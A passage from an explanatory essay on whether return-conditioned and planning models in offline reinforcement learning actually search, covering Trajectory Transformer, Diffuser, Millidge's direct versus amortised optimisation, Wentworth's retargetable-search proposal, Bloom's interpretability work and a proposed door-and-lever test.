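In the lottery-and-lever environment, suppose the model predicts each step from the current state alone and considers every recorded action. From A, it compares the ticket (most likely 0 points), walking and leaving the lever at 0 (1 point), and walking and pulling the lever to 3 (4 points). It picks the 4-point plan, although no recorded episode from A earned 4 points.

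On nine standard robot datasets, the Trajectory Transformer averaged 78.9, the Decision Transformer 74.7 and conservative Q-learning 77.6. Search therefore added little on tasks where conditioning already worked. The difference was much larger in AntMaze, where the Decision Transformer reached the goal 11.8% of the time on average and the Trajectory Transformer 84.0%. But in AntMaze the Trajectory Transformer planned with values from implicit Q-learning, a dynamic programming method. Janner, Li and Levine used these values in place of predicted returns-to-go, which gave the planner too little guidance because recorded successes are so rare in the larger mazes. Implicit Q-learning without the planner reached the goal 63.2% of the time.

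Dynamic programming therefore accounts for about 51 points of the 72-point gap, and search for the other 21. The planner's scores are also imprecise. The reported errors are consistent with 15 single attempts per dataset, so its 66.7% score on one large maze means 10 successes out of 15.

The Trajectory Transformer can also plan toward a goal state. The goal goes at the start of the sequence, and beam search finds the most probable trajectory given that goal, without using rewards. On grid maps not seen in training, this version reached 94% of the goals. It looks ahead, but it ranks plans by how well they match the training data, so it is closer to conditioning than to choosing a plan by its result.

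### Diffuser

*Planning with Diffusion for Flexible Behavior Synthesis* (Janner, Du and colleagues, 2022) introduces *Diffuser*, a model that generates a whole plan at once instead of step by step. The plan is a table with one column of states and actions for each time step. The model starts from random numbers and removes the noise in small stages. At each stage, the procedure uses a separate network that predicts returns to shift the plan toward a higher predicted return. It also resets the first state to the agent's current state. The agent takes the first action of the finished plan and then plans again.

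To reach a goal, the procedure also fixes the last state, and the model fills in the steps between, as an image model fills in a missing part of a picture. Each denoising stage uses only neighbouring time steps, so the model can join segments from its training data in new ways. After training only on straight-line routes, it generated V-shaped ones.

In both cases, the procedure aims to sample trajectories $\tau$ from

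$$\tilde p(\tau) \propto p(\tau)\,h(\tau),$$

where $p(\tau)$ is the model of recorded trajectories and $h(\tau)$ expresses the target. Because the two factors are separate, a user can change the target without retraining the trajectory model, though a new reward requires a new return predictor.

Diffuser's treatment of rewards is based on control as inference, so exact sampling from this formula would have the same optimism about luck. Janner, Du and colleagues define their planning problem with deterministic dynamics, where this optimism doesn't arise.

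### Searching before training the policy

Zhou and colleagues do most of the computation before the agent acts. Their method, *model-based return-conditioned supervised learning*, trains one network to predict the next state and reward and another to copy the recorded behaviour. Together, the networks simulate complete new episodes. The method keeps only those with a higher return than the best recorded episode and trains a return-conditioned policy on them. When acting, this policy responds to a requested return without comparing plans.

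They tested it on a point maze and three tasks for a simulated robot arm. In the maze, half of the recorded trips take a detour to the goal and half follow a more direct route but stop early. The best route combines the two. Each robot task has two phases, such as opening a drawer and grasping the object inside. Every record shows only one phase, so none runs from the start of the task to success. The maze column gives average returns, and the others give success rates in per cent.

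| Method | Point maze | Pick and place | Closed drawer | Blocked drawer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model-based return conditioning | 91.5 | 48 | 51 | 68 |
| Decision Transformer | 57.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Conservative Q-learning | 34.8 | 22 | 11 | 34 |
| COMBO (learned model with cautious values) | 56.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Plain cloning | not tested | 7 | 38 | 61 |

The best recorded return in the maze was 71.8, so the new method improved on its data there and the Decision Transformer did not.

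The robot results are weaker evidence about stitching than they seem, because plain cloning did well on both drawer tasks. In the blocked-drawer records, the first phase succeeds about 90% of the time and the second about 60%. A policy that copied both phases would complete the task about 54% of the time, close to cloning's 61%. After the first phase, the usual next action is to begin the second. The Decision Transformer was trained on the same records but was asked for success from a state where no episode had succeeded. Its failure may also be partly due to its architecture, since the cloning policy was a diffusion model. Simulating and selecting episodes helped most on the pick-and-place task, where cloning rarely succeeded.

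One weakness of the selection rule is that it compares every simulated episode with the best return in the whole dataset. In the lottery-and-lever environment, the simulation would produce an episode that earns 4 points by walking from A and pulling the lever to 3. The method would discard this episode because episodes from B already earn 4. A separate threshold for each starting state would fix the problem.

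The rule also selects lucky episodes. Suppose an agent plays two rounds and in each chooses between a certain 1 point and a ticket that gives 3 points one time in ten. If the recorded agent chose at random, it won both rounds in one episode out of 400 on average, so a dataset of 100 episodes will usually have a best return of 4. The only simulated episodes that beat this are double wins, which score 6, and a policy trained on them would always choose the ticket. It would average 0.6 points per episode, compared with 2 for always taking the certain point. Zhou and colleagues leave stochastic environments as an open problem.

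### How planners fail

A planner that chooses the plan with the highest predicted return tends to choose one whose return the model overestimates. If 100 plans are all worth 0 and the model's predictions have random errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest predicted return will be about 2.5 on average. Comparing more plans increases this overestimate. Janner, Du and colleagues report that plans from strong optimisers often look more like *adversarial examples*, inputs that exploit a network's errors, than like good behaviour.

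The Trajectory Transformer reduces this problem by considering only actions that are fairly likely under the data. But it will rarely try an action that nobody recorded, even a good one. In the lever example, it would probably miss setting 4.

Accuracy over many steps matters too. Janner, Li and Levine could not get a standard model, which predicts one step at a time, to predict a simulated humanoid's movement accurately for more than a few dozen steps. The Trajectory Transformer's predictions still looked right after 100 steps. COMBO, which also learned a model of the environment, never completed any of the three robot tasks, and Zhou and colleagues suspect that inaccurate simulated episodes caused this.

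Chance causes errors in search in two ways. An aggressive search can select lucky events along with good actions, as in the driving trials described earlier. If the planner always predicts the most probable next state, a step that ends in disaster one time in twenty will look safe in every plan.

Search is also slow. For a robot with 17 sensor readings and 6 joints, each step of a plan has 25 numbers to predict, so 256 plans of 15 steps require about 96,000 predictions for one action. Janner, Li and Levine report that choosing an action could take several seconds, which is too slow to control most physical systems. A Decision Transformer needs one pass through its network to choose an action.

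### Shortest paths from random walks

In the shortest-path example from Chen and colleagues, a conditioned model trained only on random walks found nearly optimal routes. The procedure around the network contributed to this result, so the apparent planning can't be credited to the model alone.

At each point, the procedure adjusts the network's probability for every route length *k* to favour short routes:

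$$P(k) \;\propto\; P_{\text{network}}(k)\,(11-k)^{10} .$$

It then picks a length from the adjusted probabilities, and the network predicts an action for that length. Suppose the network assigns a 3% probability to reaching the goal in two steps and 97% to reaching it in five. The factor for two steps is about 58 times the factor for five, so the procedure picks two steps about 64% of the time.

Without this adjustment, a perfectly trained model would walk at random. Choosing a length with the network's own probabilities and then an action for that length gives

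$$\sum_k P(k \mid s)\,P(a \mid s, k) = P(a \mid s),$$

which is the recorded behaviour. All of the improvement over a random walk therefore comes from selecting short lengths at test time. The network's contribution is to know which lengths are plausible from each point and which action goes with each.

This selection is simpler than search because the procedure compares possible results without generating a plan or predicting where an action leads. It works in this environment partly because moves are deterministic, so no recorded route was short because of luck. In the lottery environment, a similar preference for high returns would make the model buy the ticket. It also works because all the walks came from the same random behaviour, so the history can't mislead the model about which operator it is copying.

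The 1,000 walks of 10 steps also gave good coverage, visiting each of the 20 points about 500 times on average. If each point had two exits, a particular four-step route would appear about 20 or 30 times. This fits the finding that most generated routes were not new combinations.

### Direct and amortised optimisation

Beren Millidge (2022), in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortized Optimization*, gives a general account of the difference between the two approaches. *Direct optimisation* looks for the best answer to each problem as it arises, as a chess program does when it examines possible moves. *Amortised optimisation* learns from a dataset of problems and solutions, and then maps a new problem straight to an answer. The name comes from spreading the cost of training over many later uses. In simplified notation, with *x* for the problem and *a* for the answer,

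$$\text{direct: } a^* = \arg\max_a U(x,a) \qquad\qquad \text{amortised: } \phi^* = \arg\min_\phi \mathbb{E}_{(x,a)\sim D}\big[L(f_\phi(x),a)\big].$$

The direct method maximises a score *U* while solving the problem. The amortised method fits a network $f_\phi$ to the dataset *D* in advance, then answers with $f_\phi(x)$. In an example from a commenter on the post, a developer with a network that scores a language model's answers can either use the scores to train the model, or leave the model unchanged, generate many answers to each question and keep the one with the highest score.

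With more computing power, a direct optimiser examines more possibilities and may behave in ways it never has before, while an amortised one gets closer to the distribution of answers in its dataset. Millidge gives the example of asking a language model for a textbook from 2100 that solves the problem of aligning AI with human aims. No such book exists in the training data, so a better model would imitate present-day speculation about it more accurately. Asking a return-conditioned model for a return that no example in its data achieved is similar.

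Many systems combine the methods. The Go program AlphaGo searches through moves but uses trained networks to suggest them and judge positions. The Trajectory Transformer also searches using amortised predictions. *Beren's "Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation"*, a summary of the post, adds that direct optimisation can improve the data for an amortised system, as the simulated episodes do in Zhou and colleagues' method. A network that doesn't search at test time may therefore behave well because of search during training.

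Millidge also argues that amortised systems should be fairly predictable on unfamiliar inputs because they are likely to behave much as they did before. One commenter doubts this, since how a network's errors shrink on familiar data may be a poor guide to its behaviour on unfamiliar data. The experiments with high requested returns support the commenter. The Decision Transformer and RvS are both amortised, but when Nguyen and colleagues requested an expert's return on the HalfCheetah data, only the Decision Transformer kept to its usual behaviour.

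People also disagree about whether a network can search internally. Millidge thinks this is difficult in a single pass, which has a fixed length and can't branch, but he thinks a model could do it across several passes by writing down intermediate results. One commenter replies that the range of possible feedforward networks is large and nobody knows what they need in order to search. Another commenter points out that a network can learn rules that look goal-directed without searching.

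### A search with a replaceable target

If a trained system does contain a search process, someone might be able to change what it searches for. John Wentworth (2022), in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, proposes this as a way to make AI systems safe. (He wrote the earlier post on general-purpose search as johnswentworth.) The plan is to find the search process and the system's internal representation of the desired target, then set the process to pursue that target. This assumes that the system has such a process and represents the target in a usable form.

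The plan would remove the problem of a system learning to pursue something other than its designers intended. Choosing the right target would still be difficult, and Wentworth doesn't think the plan is reliable enough for a system far more intelligent than people.

*Highlights*, a later post, reprints much of his exchange with the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah. Shah doubts that advanced systems will rely on this kind of search, because learned shortcuts take much less computation. A system might compare ten plans or a million, but "most of the action is in which plans were generated". The process that generates the plans may be suited only to the old target.

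Wentworth replies that many shortcuts depend on the environment and not on the goal. In a maze, for example, the straight-line distance, which ignores the walls, is a useful guide to any destination. He imagines a system that repeatedly calls a general search routine on smaller problems, and he would change the target of only the outermost call. Shah accepts that this design is plausible and sees no strong reason the plan would fail for it, but he still expects real systems to be more specialised and to rely less on search.

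Another commenter uses the chess program Stockfish as a counterexample. Its search could in principle pursue a different target, such as having as many pawns as possible at some point in the game. But its methods for judging positions and its tables of solved endgames concern winning, so it would have to relearn much of its skill.

The planners described above differ in how easily they can be given new targets. The values that guide the Trajectory Transformer through AntMaze are for one goal, so a new goal would require new values. Diffuser can use the same trajectory model for many targets. The target of a return-conditioned model is also easy to change, but this alone doesn't show that the model searches.

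### What the requested return does inside the network

Joseph Bloom's *Decision Transformer Interpretability* (2023) examined a small trained model whose task was to cross a grid to a goal square while avoiding randomly moving obstacles. Reaching the goal earned up to 1 point, with more for arriving sooner. Hitting a wall or an obstacle earned −1, and surviving without reaching the goal earned 0. The model had one transformer layer with two *attention heads*, the components that move information between items in the input. Its input was only the current state and the requested return.

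The achieved return followed the requested return in an S-shaped curve. The two matched for requests of −1, 0 and about 1, but Bloom notes that the agent tended to earn about 0.8 when asked for 0.3. To earn 0.3, it would have to arrive late, which it could try to do by turning on the spot. Bloom points out that the moving obstacles make precise timing hard, and that few training episodes had low positive returns.

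Inside the network, Bloom found rules that combine a requested return and a feature of the state to produce an action. For example, when the request was positive and an obstacle was directly ahead, the model avoided moving forward. To locate these rules, Bloom replaced the output of one component at a time with its average and watched what changed:

- Without the first attention head, a model with a request for −1 entered the goal square from above, which it normally avoids.
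- Without the second head, a model with a request for 0.9 walked into obstacles.
- Without the feedforward part of the layer, a model with a request for −1 entered the goal from the left.

The components that kept the model out of the goal square therefore depended on the direction it came from. A search over the results of actions would not need separate rules for each direction. When asked for a return of −1, the model walked into obstacles but still avoided walls, although hitting a wall would also have earned −1. Both findings are consistent with a model that relies on a collection of learned associations.

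Results from a single-layer model with no history provide little evidence about larger models, because such a model has little room for search. Bloom calls the analysis a proof of concept. In *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of a GridWorld Agent-Simulator*, Bloom applied the approach to a model for a memory task. That model imitated successful or unsuccessful agents depending on the requested return, but Bloom had not yet found a well-understood mechanism for this.

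### What a sweep can show about search

Without access to a network's internal calculations, researchers have to judge from its behaviour. Each pattern in a sweep of requested returns could come from either kind of system, for different reasons:

| Pattern | A system that searches could produce it if | A system that doesn't search could produce it if |
|---|---|---|
| The achieved return keeps rising with the request, past the best record | Its predictions are accurate for new plans | A simple rule links returns to actions, as with the lever |
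| The achieved return stays flat | It has reached the best plan it can find, or it ignores the request | It gives the request little weight and behaves as usual |
| The achieved return collapses | High requests lead it to plans whose results it overestimates | The unfamiliar number disrupts the whole calculation |
| The achieved return jumps between known levels | It considers only whole recorded behaviours, or nothing in between is possible | The data come from a few policies, and the request selects one |

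A flat curve is weak evidence against search unless some other system does much better with the same data. On HalfCheetah's medium data, the Decision Transformer scored about 42.5 however high a return was requested. The Trajectory Transformer, which does search, scored only 46.9. A system that searched well might therefore have produced nearly the same curve, because the data contain little information about running faster. In the point maze, by contrast, Zhou and colleagues showed that the data were good enough to reach a return of 91.5, so the Decision Transformer's 57.2 reflects how it used the data.

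Jumps between known levels of performance are stronger evidence. On Walker's medium-expert data, for example, RvS reached only two levels. A system that could predict the results of both behaviours could earn an intermediate return by walking like the expert for part of the episode and like the medium policy for the rest. The RvS network apparently didn't do this, although it might have been unable to predict whether switching in mid-stride would make the robot fall.

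A system that fails to reach an unseen target may still search competently. It may have a poor model of the environment, or it may never have learned what the requested return means, perhaps because returns carried no useful information during training. Success can also mislead, since a network may reach a new target because the target resembles old ones, or because the network learned from the results of a search that someone else ran.

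### A test that would separate them

A better experiment would use targets that require a new combination but can't be reached by imitating similar targets. For example, an agent could choose one of five doors and then one of five levers, each with a fixed number of points:

| Door | Lever worth 2 | Lever worth 14 | Lever worth 32 | Lever worth 45 | Lever worth 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 15 | 27 | **45** | 58 | 77 |
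| 29 | 31 | 43 | 61 | **74** | 93 |
| 38 | 40 | 52 | 70 | 83 | **102** |
| 54 | **56** | 68 | 86 | 99 | 118 |
| 71 | 73 | **85** | 103 | 116 | 135 |

The training data would contain many episodes of every combination except the five in bold. Every door and lever would still appear in four other combinations, so the data would show what each is worth.

When the requested total is 74, the nearest recorded totals are 73, which starts with door 71, and 77, which starts with door 13. Both doors are wrong. The nearest recorded totals also start with the wrong doors for the other four missing totals, so a network that copies the response to a similar request will fail at the first step. A system that compares the results of different combinations will find that door 29 and the lever worth 45 give 74. Choosing a door at random would succeed at most one time in five.

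Several checks would make a failure easier to interpret. Asking the model for the 20 recorded totals would show whether its actions depend on the request. Training the same network to predict rewards would show whether it can learn how much reward each door and lever gives. If it can, the researchers could run a simple planner on those predictions to confirm that they are accurate enough to find the missing totals. If the model passes these checks and still fails on the missing totals, it has learned the necessary information but doesn't use it to choose an action.

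The researchers could also repeat the test with doors worth 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 and levers worth 1 to 5. A missing total of 34 would then lie between 33 and 35, which both use the same door as 34. A model that succeeds on this version and fails on the irregular one is relying on similarity between targets.

Success on the irregular version would be harder to explain without some internal comparison of combinations, but the network might instead have learned a special rule for these numbers. To help distinguish the two, researchers could change one lever's value after training and give the model a few episodes that show only the new value. A system that searches could use the new value with every door, whereas one with a fixed rule linking totals to doors would keep choosing the old combinations. The researchers would need to let both systems learn from the new episodes, since otherwise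 even a good searcher would plan with the old value.
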